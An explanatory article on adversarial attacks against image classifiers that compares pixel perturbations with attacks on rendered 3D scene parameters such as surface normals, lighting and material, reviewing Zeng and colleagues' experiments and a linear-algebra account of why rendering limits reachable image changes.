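# Adversarial attacks on 3D scene parameters compared with attacks on pixels: success rates and real-world risk

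## How a scene becomes an image, and where an attacker can intervene

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they changed the answers of image classifiers by adjusting pixels by amounts that people could hardly notice. The best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, is a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels correctly. When a faint pattern that looks like noise is added, people still see the same panda, but the network labels it "gibbon". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built such patterns by moving each colour value up or down by about the smallest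 step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

In a *pixel attack*, the attacker changes each pixel of the input image independently, which requires control of the image file. Someone trying to fool a camera on a car or over a doorway rarely has that control, but they can change what is in front of the lens, such as an object's tilt, its finish or the lamp that lights it. Researchers study such changes with computer graphics, where a program turns a description of a three-dimensional scene into a picture. In a *physical-parameter attack*, the attacker may edit only that description. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, made the first direct comparison of the two attacks and found that changes to the scene succeeded less often than changes to pixels.

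The questions are how large the gap in success rates is when both attackers face the same limit on visible change, what causes it, and what it implies for risk. A lower success rate for scene attacks might mean that realistic threats are smaller than the pixel experiments suggest. Or the scene attacks that do succeed might matter more, because somebody could carry them out with a real object under a real light.

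### From scene to prediction

A *renderer* $r$ takes a list of scene parameters $X$ and computes an image $Y = r(X)$. A network $f$ then takes the image and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. The whole pipeline is $f(r(X))$.

A pixel attack enters at $Y$ and adds any change $\Delta Y$ it likes, up to some limit on size. A physical-parameter attack enters one step earlier. It changes the scene by $\Delta X$, and the image then changes by

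$$\Delta Y = r(X + \Delta X) - r(X).$$

The attacker chooses a scene change $\Delta X$, and the renderer determines the resulting image change $\Delta Y$. The *reachable image changes* are all the $\Delta Y$ that some allowed $\Delta X$ can produce.

Which numbers make up $X$ depends on the renderer, but most of them play a part in one formula, the rendering equation. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, a recent attack on vehicle detectors, use it in this form:

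$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\omega_i)\, (\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

The left side is the light that leaves a surface point towards the camera, in direction $\omega_o$. To get it, the renderer adds up the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ in the hemisphere above the point. It weights each contribution by how much of that light the surface sends towards the camera ($f_r$) and by how squarely the light strikes the surface ($\omega_i \cdot n$).

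The *surface normal* $n$ is the direction the surface faces at that point. Two angles specify a direction, so Zeng and colleagues store the normals as an image with two numbers per pixel. Turning a normal away from the lamp darkens its pixel.

The incoming light $L_i$ usually comes from an *environment map*, a panorama that records how much light arrives from each direction, as if from a distant sphere around the scene. The renderer in *Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network* (2017), which Zeng and colleagues adopted, uses a panorama of 64 by 128 directions, or 8,192 in all. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) describes light with only 49 coefficients per colour channel. These coefficients multiply smooth patterns on the sphere, called spherical harmonics, which excludes sharp-edged and unnatural lighting.

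*Material* is the function $f_r$, called the bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF), which gives the strength of the reflection for each pair of incoming and outgoing light directions. Chalk and chrome look different because their BRDFs differ. *Albedo* is the fraction of light of each colour that a surface point reflects, roughly its paint colour. On a perfectly matte surface, $f_r$ is the albedo divided by $\pi$ in every direction, and a pixel's colour is then the albedo times the light that falls on that point. Lou and colleagues keep albedo separate from two other material parameters, roughness and metallic, so that they can change the paint colour without changing the shine.

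*Shape* is normally a mesh of triangles, and its parameters are the positions of the corners. *Pose* is where the object sits and how it is turned, described by three numbers for position and three for rotation. The *camera* has its own position, direction and angle of view. Zeng and colleagues hold the camera fixed, which makes their approach only somewhat less general, because turning an object and walking around it produce similar pictures apart from the lighting and background.

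These parameters differ greatly in how much of the image they affect. Changing one entry in a map of normals affects essentially one pixel, but an entry in the environment map affects every surface point that faces that part of the panorama, and a rotation moves the whole object across the image.

### Carrying the gradient back to the scene

To attack efficiently, an attacker needs to know which small change does the most damage. Let $C$ be a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. For pixels, backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, also computes the gradient $\partial C / \partial Y$, which lists how much $C$ changes when each pixel value changes slightly. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers $C$. They explain that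 this works because tiny effects add up. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large for an image because $n$ is very large, even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$.

With a scene in front of the image, the gradient has further to travel. A *differentiable renderer* outputs, besides the picture, how each pixel changes when a scene parameter changes slightly. The chain rule of calculus then joins the two pieces:

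$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial X_k} = \sum_{i} \frac{\partial C}{\partial Y_i}\,\frac{\partial Y_i}{\partial X_k}$$

Here $k$ indexes the scene parameters and $i$ the pixel values. If $X_k$ is a lamp's brightness, raising it may help the attacker at some pixels and hurt at others, and the gradient gives only the net effect. The attacker takes a small step against the gradient, renders again and repeats. Zeng and colleagues allow up to 120 such steps and, like Goodfellow and colleagues, use only the signs of the gradient's components.

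In the method of Liu and colleagues, an object's shape also affects the image through shading, because moving a corner of a triangle tilts the triangle's normal. The derivative of the normal $n$ with respect to the corner is $h n^{\mathsf T} / \lVert h \rVert^2$, where $h$ runs from the opposite edge to the corner along the triangle's height. The size of this derivative is $1/\lVert h \rVert$, so a smaller triangle tilts more for a given movement. On a fine mesh, an attacker can therefore change the shading considerably while barely moving the surface.

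Not every step in rendering has a useful derivative. *Differentiable Rendering*, a survey by Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), traces the problem to visibility. For each pixel, the renderer makes an all-or-nothing choice of the triangle nearest the camera. If a pixel lies inside a plain white triangle on a black background, moving a corner of the triangle slightly leaves the pixel white, so the derivative is zero. Moving the corner far enough suddenly turns the pixel black, a change the derivative does not predict. Some renderers substitute an approximate gradient, while others blur the edges so that the change is gradual. Liu and colleagues leave visibility out, arguing that it does not matter for infinitesimally small changes.

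When a renderer supplies no gradients at all, the attacker can estimate them by trial. Nudge one parameter up by a small $\delta$, render and run the network; nudge it down by the same amount and do it again; then divide the difference in cost by the distance between the two:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial X_k} \approx \frac{C(X + \delta e_k) - C(X - \delta e_k)}{2\delta}$$

where $e_k$ is 1 for parameter $k$ and 0 for all others. This is a *finite-difference* estimate. It lets an attacker use any renderer, and Zeng and colleagues use it with Blender, an open-source graphics program whose images are better than those of their differentiable renderer. The price is two renderings per parameter per step. For an object's pose that is trivial. For a map of normals the size of their 448-by-448 images it would come to about 800,000 renderings per step, so in practice the method suits scenes described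 by a handful of numbers.

Gradients from a differentiable renderer do not always guide an attack better than other search methods. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched for object poses that would make a classifier output a particular wrong label. Finite differences reached the label in a median of 92% of trials, random search in 78%, and gradients from a differentiable renderer in 32%. They warn that the 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures, partly because the renderers differ, but they also found the gradients surprisingly noisy. An attack on a scene may therefore fail because the search was poor.

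There is still a trade-off between image quality and access to gradients. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for evaluating attacks, notes that the photorealistic game engine Unreal Engine is not differentiable. *UNDREAM* (2025) presents software that connects photorealistic simulators to differentiable renderers, so an attacker can use gradients to optimise an object's appearance and still test it in a realistic setting.

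### Goals, access and the limit on visible change

An attack can be *untargeted*, aiming for any wrong answer, or *targeted*, aiming for a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, which is harder. Liu and colleagues use one loss function for both. Its first term lowers the network's confidence in the true label, and an optional second term raises its confidence in the chosen one. Zeng and colleagues run only untargeted attacks, which minimize the score of the true label.

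The attacker's access matters as much as the goal. In a *white-box* attack, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which for image attacks means access to the network's gradients in practice. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST lists the finite-difference method, which it calls zeroth-order optimization, among the black-box techniques. The method needs only outputs, but they must include the network's confidence scores. If a system returns only a label, a tiny change to the input nearly always leaves the label the same and the estimated gradient is zero, so attackers use other searches. They can also build the attack on a different network whose gradients they have and hope that it transfers to the target.

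The *success rate* is the share of initially correct predictions that an attack turns into wrong ones. Papers on object detectors, which must find an object as well as name it, often report a fall in average precision instead. Average precision is a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, and a fall in it is not interchangeable with a success rate.

A success rate means little without a limit on how much the attacker may change, because turning the whole image black would defeat any classifier. A *pixel budget* limits how far the attacked image's pixel values may differ from the original's. With their differentiable renderer, Zeng and colleagues cap the change in any colour value at 18 on a scale of 0 to 255. After each step, they render the altered scene and reduce any larger change to that limit. The reduced image no longer corresponds exactly to the scene, so they take small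 steps to make such reductions rare. With Blender, they set no hard cap and instead add a penalty for the size of the image change to the loss function.

They also report how visible the finished attack is. Their measure is *perceptibility*, $p$, the root-mean-square colour change per pixel:

$$p = \left( \frac{1}{W H} \sum_{w=1}^{W} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert \Delta y_{w,h} \rVert_2^2 \right)^{1/2}$$

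$W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image, and $\Delta y_{w,h}$ is the change in one pixel's red, green and blue values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used much the same quantity for greyscale digits. $p$ is usually reported in thousandths. If every colour value in an image changes by one level out of 255, $p$ is $\sqrt{3}/255$, or 6.8 thousandths. If every value changes by the full 18 levels, $p$ is about 122 thousandths. Because $p$ is an average, it doesn't show where the change falls. Changing one pixel in a hundred by ten levels gives the same $p$ as changing every pixel by one level, although a person might well notice only the first.

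Zeng and colleagues deliberately measured every attack by how much it changed the pixels of the final image. Scene parameters have different units, and there is no obvious way to compare a degree of rotation with a brighter lamp, but measuring in pixels put changes to lighting, material and raw pixels on one scale. Liu and colleagues limit the scene parameters themselves. They argue that limits on pixel change have no security motivation, because a scene can change a great deal in pixel terms and still look entirely natural. Much of the disagreement over how dangerous these attacks are comes from this choice between measuring pixels and measuring scene parameters.

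### Why a painted texture falls in between

A *texture* is a map of albedo over an object's surface, in effect its paint job. It is a physical parameter of the scene, but an attacker can change it point by point and so has much of the freedom that a pixel attack gives.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes how a simple renderer turns a texture $x$ into the image $Mx + b$ when the pose, lighting and camera are fixed. The matrix $M$ records which texture points land on which pixels and how strongly, and $b$ holds everything the texture does not affect, such as the background. If each pixel on the object draws on its own patch of texture, the attacker can set those pixels almost independently. Conversely, Zeng and colleagues observe that any pixel attack can be read as a change of albedo at each pixel.

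An attacker who paints an object has less freedom than one who edits pixels. Albedo lies between 0 and 1, so on a matte surface paint can darken a spot to black but cannot make it brighter than white paint would be under the same light. The painter also cannot change the background. The same paint has to work from every view of the object, whereas a pixel attacker can make a new pattern for each photograph. Athalye and colleagues deal with this by optimising the texture over many random poses and lighting conditions at once, and they report that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the texture.

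Most current work on physical attacks is of this intermediate kind. As *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes, researchers moved from printed pictures to printed patches and then to the surface textures of 3D objects such as vehicles. Lou and colleagues reconstruct a car's normals, roughness, metallic finish and albedo, but their attack runs gradient descent only on the albedo. When such camouflage defeats a detector, it is good evidence that pixel-like control of a surface still works in real paint, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do by changing the lighting or rotating an object.

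Some changes of shape may also belong in the same category as paint. Alcorn and colleagues argue that the tiny surface displacements that Liu and colleagues used, which change the shading but not the outline, have much the same effect as a new texture.

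## The direct comparison under a shared pixel budget

An attacker who can repaint an object point by point has nearly as much control as one who edits pixels, so a clean comparison between pixel and scene attacks has to exclude repainting. Zeng and colleagues excluded it in their main experiment, letting the attacker change only an object's surface normals, lighting or material, or all three together. They then attacked the raw pixels of the same images with the same method. The work first appeared online in November 2017 and then at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, in June 2019.

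### Objects, networks and attack

The objects came from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models in 55 categories such as caps, benches and lamps. For each category, the team picked 125 models at random and rendered each from four fixed viewpoints, which gave 500 training images, and made another 200 images for testing. They attacked two classifiers, the 8-layer AlexNet and the 34-layer ResNet-34. Both were already trained to classify photographs, and the team trained them further on the renderings. AlexNet then labelled 73.59% of the test images correctly and ResNet-34 79.35%.

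For the attacks, the team chose correctly classified images across the categories on which ResNet-34 was most confident, then dropped 22 that AlexNet misclassified, leaving 233. These images are harder to attack than average ones, especially against ResNet-34, because they were selected for its high confidence, whereas AlexNet only had to classify them correctly. This may explain some of the difference between the two networks' results.

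The attack repeats the gradient-sign method until another label scores higher than the true one, or for at most 120 steps. The step size is 0.002 for pixel values, 0.003 for lighting and material, and 0.004 for normals. These step sizes have different units, so 120 steps may not have carried each attack equally far. In an interview at the conference, first author Xiaohui Zeng called the algorithm "not really fancy" and said the team worked in simulators because physical changes are hard to make and photograph in real settings.

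For a second task, the team used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, each with questions about it. One question asks how many other purple objects have the same shape as the purple matte object. The network under attack, IEP (*Inferring and Executing Programs*), turns the question into a small program and assembles a neural network that runs it on the picture. The team used the published model unchanged, on 100 images for which it answered every question correctly. The reported percentages are consistent with 300 image-question pairs, or three questions per image. For a fixed question, the task is a kind of classification with the possible answers as labels.

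### Why both attackers got the same budget

Every attack with the differentiable renderer had to stay within the cap of 18 levels. A shared budget like this is meant to rule out changes that would alter a person's answer as well as the network's. Without one, an attacker could turn a red cube blue and claim success when the network stopped calling it red. Zeng and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem on CLEVR, where one of their attacks often worked mainly by changing the colour of the object the question was about. They inspected the results and concluded that the penalty on visible change had kept the original answers correct.

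Some CLEVR questions ask whether an object is metal or rubber. Changes of material did not defeat these questions significantly more often than others. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the budget's limit on visible change, which kept the material from changing enough to look like a different one.

Liu and colleagues object that a large change in pixels can look entirely natural, which is a good reason not to use a pixel budget to measure what an attacker could do outdoors. However, limiting all changes to the same size in pixels is a sensible way to compare how sensitive a network is to different kinds of image change.

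### Results with gradients through the renderer

The table gives the results that Zeng and colleagues reported, with perceptibility $p$ in thousandths.

| What the attacker changes | AlexNet success | $p$ | ResNet-34 success | $p$ | CLEVR success | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 | 96.33% | 2.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 | 83.67% | 6.8 |
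| Lighting | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 | 48.67% | 9.5 |
| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 | 8.33% | 12.3 |
| All three scene parameters | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 | 90.67% | 8.8 |

On ResNet-34, the pixel attack worked on 232 of 233 images, changes to the normals on 206, changes to the lighting on 33 and changes to the material on 8. The order is the same for AlexNet and for CLEVR. On ResNet-34, the attacks that succeeded less often also changed the image more when they did succeed. The pixel attack shifted a typical colour value by about three quarters of one level, the lighting attack by about four levels and the material attack by about eight.

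When the attacker could change all three scene parameters together, most of the gap in success disappeared. The combined attack worked on 221 of the 233 images for ResNet-34, 11 fewer than the pixel attack, and came within six percentage points of the pixel attack on every task. Its changes were still more visible, with an average $p$ about three times that of the pixel attack on both classifiers and about four times on CLEVR. In one white-box example, however, a very faint change to the scene, with a $p$ of 4.7, made a network call a bench a table with 98.9% confidence.

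These averages seem to cover only successful attacks. If so, the 55.2 for material on ResNet-34 is an average over eight images and excludes the 225 on which the attack failed. The pixel attack's 5.1 is an average over 232 images, so the two figures describe different sets of images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, advises comparing attacks example by example instead of through averages over a dataset. For this experiment, that would mean finding how much visible change each attack needs on the same image. The 3.43% success rate is also uncertain, because with eight successes out of 233, sampling error alone allows a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

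$p$ is also not the smallest change that would have worked, because the attack stops at its first success and the result depends on the step size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single step of 0.002 in every colour value already produces a $p$ of 3.5. The pixel attacks average 5.1, so they probably ended within the first few steps. With finer steps, they might have succeeded with an even smaller change.

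The combined attack shows the same problem more clearly. An attacker who can change normals, lighting and material can also leave the last two alone, so on any given image the least visible combined attack can't be more visible than the least visible attack on normals. Yet the average $p$ on ResNet-34 rose from 9.3 for normals alone to 16.4 for all three. The combined attack succeeded on 15 more images, but these probably don't explain the rise, even if they were harder to attack. If the combined attack had matched the normals attack on the other 206, those 15 would need an average $p$ of about 114, close to the maximum of 122 that the cap permits. The search method is a likelier cause. A gradient-sign step changes every parameter by the full amount, however little that parameter helps, so each step changes the lighting and material along with the normals. A scene attacker who searched for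 the least visible change could probably get below three times the visibility of a pixel attack.

It is also unclear how often the budget caused attacks to fail. Even the highest average change in the table is less than half the cap. But the cap applies to each colour value separately, so a bright highlight could reach the limit of 18 levels while the rest of the picture barely changed. Some lighting attacks may instead have run out of steps with much of the budget unused. In a supplement, Zeng and colleagues plot the average probability of the true label against the number of steps. Pixel attacks often succeed very quickly, while scene attacks take much longer, and those on lighting and material are the slowest.

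A curve of success against budget would have been more useful, and the checklist recommends plotting one until the attacks reach 100%. With a single cap, the size of the gap depends on the cap the researchers chose. At a cap of two levels, for instance, $p$ could not exceed 13.6. Many of the lighting attacks behind the average of 29.3 would be impossible, while most pixel attacks that move a typical colour value by less than one level would still be allowed. A looser cap could have helped only the scene attacker, since the pixel attacker was already at or near 100%.

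### The explanation from local and global parameters

Zeng and colleagues explain the ranking by how much of the image each parameter affects. Networks are easiest to fool with local changes, and of the three scene parameters, only the normals allow them. Changing the lighting or the material alters many pixels at once, including some that the attacker would do better to leave unchanged. They think the combined attack does best because the brightness of each pixel depends on all three parameters together.

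This account fits the ranking of normals on all three networks, but it explains less about lighting and material. Both are global, yet lighting attacks succeeded four times as often as material attacks on ResNet-34 and almost six times as often on CLEVR. Another factor must explain this difference, perhaps the number of independent values that describe each parameter.

There is a further difficulty with counting the normals attack as an attack on a physical scene. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, which alters the mesh of an object directly, object that Zeng and colleagues changed a flat map of normals under a fixed camera. This may limit what the attacker can do, they argue, and may also produce implausible shapes. The second worry has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a surface has height $z(x, y)$ above the image plane. Its normal at each point depends on the two slopes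 $\partial z/\partial x$ and $\partial z/\partial y$, and for any smooth surface these slopes must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial y}\right).$$

An attacker who sets two numbers freely at every pixel will usually break this rule, and then no single smooth surface has those normals. Some of the 206 successes on ResNet-34 may therefore involve objects that nobody could build. The same may be true of the combined attack, since lighting and material achieve so little without the normals. The gap nearly disappears, possibly in large part because the normals behave much like pixels.

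### Results without gradients through the renderer

The Blender experiment avoids this problem because the attacker controls only things that a person could adjust. Each ShapeNet scene has 14 adjustable parameters, five for the lighting and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. The camera viewed each object from 20 degrees above the horizontal, from a random direction within a half circle. AlexNet classified 65.89% of these images correctly, and ResNet-34 68.88%. Zeng and colleagues found 51 categories with at least two correctly classified images and took the two classified most confidently from each, for 102 targets. The attacker had to estimate gradients by finite differences, and the attack penalised visible change instead of setting a hard cap on it.

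Pixel attacks succeeded on 99 of the 102 images for AlexNet and on all 102 for ResNet-34, while scene attacks succeeded on 14 and 6, respectively. This gap is far wider than the one between the pixel attack and the combined attack above, and the scene parameters here are much more plausibly physical. The difference between 14 and 6 is weak evidence about which network is more robust, because the attack had 500 steps against AlexNet and only 200 against ResNet-34.

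On CLEVR, the pixel attack succeeded 66 times out of 100 within 500 steps, and the scene attack succeeded 22 times. The pixel attack then continued to 1,200 steps and reached 93 successes, but the scene attack stopped at 500 because of the compute it required. These runs therefore don't show how many successes the scene attack would have reached with the same extra steps.

The absence of a hard cap also makes the success rates harder to interpret. For attacks without a bound, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate. Zeng and colleagues plot both in their supplement, where the scene attacks are much less likely to succeed than the pixel attacks and change the image more. They attribute this to the coupling of pixels, which they think makes the search harder for gradient-based methods. They add that a more powerful optimiser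 might find more adversarial scenes, so a weak search may instead explain the results.

The successful attacks do have the advantage of being interpretable. In a talk at the conference, Zeng and colleagues showed a cap that the network classified as a helmet, with 49.6% confidence, after a handful of edits. The attack turned the cap by about half a degree on one axis and by less than a fifth of a degree on the other two. It also moved the cap by two thousandths of a Blender unit, shifted its red, green and blue by 9%, 5% and 5% of their range, and adjusted the strength and angle of the light. On CLEVR, a similar set of small edits changed the answer to the question about purple objects from 0 to 1. Those edits included moving a lamp, rotating one object, shifting a second and recolouring a third. Zeng and colleagues think that a finely controlled robot could in theory set up such scenes.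 But the precision required is a reason for caution, since a cap on someone's head never stays still to within half a degree.

Because the edits fall into four groups, the team could also work out which ones mattered. They applied all 16 combinations of an attack's lighting, rotation, position and colour changes and measured the true label's score each time. In one case, changing colour and rotation together lowered the score by about the sum of their separate effects. In another, rotation did almost nothing alone, but adding it to the colour change produced a drop of 26%. One image was sensitive mainly to colour and another mainly to rotation. A pixel attack can't be analysed this way because the parts of its pattern have no meaning of their own.

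It is hard to say how much of the failure in Blender came from keeping the change small, but a follow-up with three of the same authors gives some idea. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) again rendered ShapeNet objects in Blender and tested AlexNet and ResNet-34, but let nine lighting and camera parameters vary over wide ranges with no pixel budget. After 500 steps of search by reinforcement learning, the average probability of the true label had fallen from 64% to 2% on AlexNet and from 69% to 13% on ResNet-34, though it had barely moved after the first 100 steps. The follow-up also changed the search method, so the whole drop can't be attributed to removing the budget, and an average probability isn't a success rate. Still, the same two kinds of network that mostly withstood small changes in Blender did badly once the changes could be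 large.

### Trying to rebuild a pixel attack from a scene

Zeng and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse. They began with a successful pixel attack, which had turned an image $Y$ into $Y + \Delta Y$, and asked whether any change to the scene would produce the same picture. With the differentiable renderer $r$, they searched for a scene change $\Delta X$ that made the following distance as small as possible:

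$$\lVert Y + \Delta Y - r(X + \Delta X) \rVert_1$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the attacked image and the new rendering. A small distance and the same wrong label would have shown that the pixel pattern corresponds to something that could happen in a scene. They tried two optimisers and three learning rates.

The search almost always failed. On AlexNet, the wrong label survived in only 8 cases, and in the vast majority of the others the network returned to the correct label. In their talk, Zeng and colleagues said they could not explain the pixel attack in 97% of cases. They conjectured that most pixel attacks are physically "inauthentic", meaning that no simple change to a scene would produce them. They also saw a possible defence, since rebuilding an image from an estimated scene might remove the adversarial pattern.

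The 97% figure makes the result sound stronger than it is. Zeng and colleagues report that the distance stayed mostly constant during the search, so the optimiser made little progress. A search that makes no progress leaves the scene unchanged, and an unchanged scene renders to the original image, which the network had already classified correctly. The correct label would therefore be expected to return whether or not a suitable scene exists. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may not exist or that their methods may be unable to find it.

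The reverse test also sets a much stricter task than an attacker faces, because it required one particular pattern of pixel changes, while an attacker needs only any wrong label. With the same renderer and scene parameters, the combined attack fooled AlexNet on 220 of the 233 images, so changing the scene parameters could produce adversarial images, even if it could not reproduce the ones that the pixel attack had found.

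### From a strong claim to a narrower one

The exact percentages come from two small classifiers from the 2010s and the one question-answering network, and the classifiers were tested on renderings of single objects. A larger network with more varied training might resist both lighting changes and pixel attacks better, so the gap could widen or narrow. Lighting is still a weakness. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) presents an attack on vision-language models, which link pictures with text. The attack changes the lighting by adjusting the internal representation of a relighting model instead of editing pixels.

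Zeng and colleagues changed how they described the result between 2017 and 2019. In the first version's abstract, they presented it as an important finding that attacking the physical space is much more difficult, with a much lower success rate. They took the failed reverse test as a sign that pixel attacks are inauthentic. In the later abstract, they dropped the word "much" and put more emphasis on scene attacks succeeding at all, which they treated as the more serious concern. On their conference poster, they limited the negative result to what "current optimization algorithms" can find, although their supplement still describes scene attacks as much more difficult. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the combined attack reached 94.85%.

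Other researchers have repeated the strong form of the claim. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020), which studies attacks on simulated agents that move through a building and answer questions about it, cites earlier studies for the view that attacking 3D space is much more difficult than attacking images. It uses this view to help explain why attacks built with a differentiable renderer became less effective in the agents' original renderer. The comparison between pixels and scene parameters never measured how much effectiveness attacks lose when the renderer changes.

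## Why rendering limits the image changes an attacker can reach

A scene attacker can't set each pixel's change separately, as a pixel attacker can, because the renderer determines the proportions in which pixels change. Zeng and colleagues explain their ranking of attacks by how many pixels each parameter changes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a gradient-sign attack on pixels also changes nearly every pixel. Linear algebra shows how much the renderer limits the attacker and gives figures to compare with the measured ones.

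### The Jacobian of a renderer

Suppose the scene has $n$ parameters and the image has $d$ colour values, three for each pixel. The renderer's *Jacobian* $J$ is a table with $d$ rows and $n$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the derivative $\partial Y_i / \partial X_k$, which a differentiable renderer supplies. For a small change of the scene,

$$\Delta Y \approx J\,\Delta X = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta X_k\, J_k .$$

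Each column $J_k$ has one number per colour value, so it can be viewed as a picture. For a lamp's brightness, $J_k$ shows the object lit by that lamp alone. For one entry in a map of normals, $J_k$ is zero except at a single pixel. Every small image change the attacker can make is a weighted sum of these pictures, with weights $\Delta X_k$ that the attacker chooses. The set of all such sums is the *column space* of $J$. Its dimension, the *rank* of $J$, is the number of columns left after discarding, one at a time, any that are weighted sums of the others.

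The rank matters more than how much of the image each parameter affects. An attacker who could adjust the strengths of $d$ different wave patterns, each covering the whole image, could produce every image change that a pixel attacker can, because any image is a sum of such waves. Lighting gives an attacker little control because its columns are few or nearly redundant. Normals give a lot of control because they have many columns that don't overlap.

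The formula holds for both small and large lighting changes because light adds up. Doubling a lamp's brightness doubles its contribution to every pixel, until a pixel reaches full white. When an object's pose changes, the formula holds only for tiny movements. Turning a chair by 90 degrees produces an image that no weighted sum of the changes from tiny movements would match, so the argument that follows doesn't apply to attackers who are allowed to make large pose changes.

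### The shortest change that works

The simplest classifier is a linear one with two labels. It computes a score $g \cdot Y + b$ for an image $Y$ and outputs the true label when the score is positive. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. The *margin* $M$ is the original image's score, so the attacker has to lower the score from $M$ to zero.

Let $S$ be the column space of $J$, and let $P_S\, g$ be the projection of $g$ onto it, which is the part of $g$ that lies within $S$. The rest of $g$ is at right angles to everything the attacker can do. For any reachable change, therefore, $g \cdot \Delta Y = (P_S\, g) \cdot \Delta Y$, and this product is never larger than the lengths of its two vectors multiplied together. The shortest change that brings the score to zero has length

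$$\lVert \Delta Y \rVert_{\min} = \frac{M}{\lVert P_S\, g \rVert},$$

and the attacker achieves it by moving directly against $P_S\, g$. For a pixel attacker, $S$ is the whole space and the shortest change is $M / \lVert g \rVert$. A scene attacker needs a change that is longer by the factor $\lVert g \rVert / \lVert P_S\, g \rVert$. Since perceptibility $p$ is the length of $\Delta Y$ divided by the square root of the number of pixels, a successful scene attack should also have a $p$ that is larger by this factor.

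The factor can be infinite. Suppose a classifier compares the brightness of the left half of an image with that of the right half, and the attacker can only use a lamp that adds the same light to both. The added light cancels out in the comparison, so no setting of the lamp changes the answer. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, make the general point that when $S$ is at right angles to the gradient, no movement within $S$ brings the image closer to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes.

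The factor can also be 1 when the attacker has only one control. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a task in which each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter throughout. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up all the pixels, without using the direction of the line. Its gradient is then the same at every pixel, so an attacker who can only brighten or darken the whole image evenly does as well as one who controls every pixel.

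### What a random subspace costs

A useful reference point between these extremes is a set of reachable changes that has no special relation to the classifier. Suppose $S$ is a random subspace of dimension $m$, the set of all weighted sums of $m$ randomly chosen images. The squared components of the gradient's direction add up to 1 over all $d$ dimensions, and a random subspace contains on average $m/d$ of that total. The projection of $g$ onto $S$ is therefore about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times as long as $g$, which makes the shortest successful change longer by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$.

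Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turn this estimate into a theorem. Let $r^*$ be the smallest change of any kind that alters a linear classifier's answer, and $r_S^*$ the smallest such change within $S$. With high probability,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\lVert r^* \rVert \;\le\; \lVert r_S^* \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\lVert r^* \rVert .$$

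The constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ account for randomness in the choice of subspace. They depend on $m$ and the desired confidence level, but not on $d$, and both approach 1 as $m$ grows. When $m$ is 1, the attacker has one random direction and needs a change about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as in the worst case, which is why ordinary noise rarely fools a network.

Because of the square root, losing most of the dimensions increases the necessary change surprisingly little. With $m = 0.01d$, the attacker has lost 99% of the dimensions but needs a change only 10 times as large. Fawzi and his co-authors note that a change ten times the minimum might still be imperceptible in a complex image.

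Real networks aren't linear, so their decision boundaries bend. The theorem extends to them when the bending is slight. To measure it, take a point on the boundary between two labels and find the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying entirely on one side. Do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary. The condition, for every label $k$ whose boundary is close enough to matter, is

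$$\kappa_k\,\lVert r^k \rVert \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\lVert r^k \rVert$ is the distance from the image to the boundary with label $k$. Under this condition, the same square-root law holds with slightly looser constants, 0.875 on the lower side and 1.45 on the upper.

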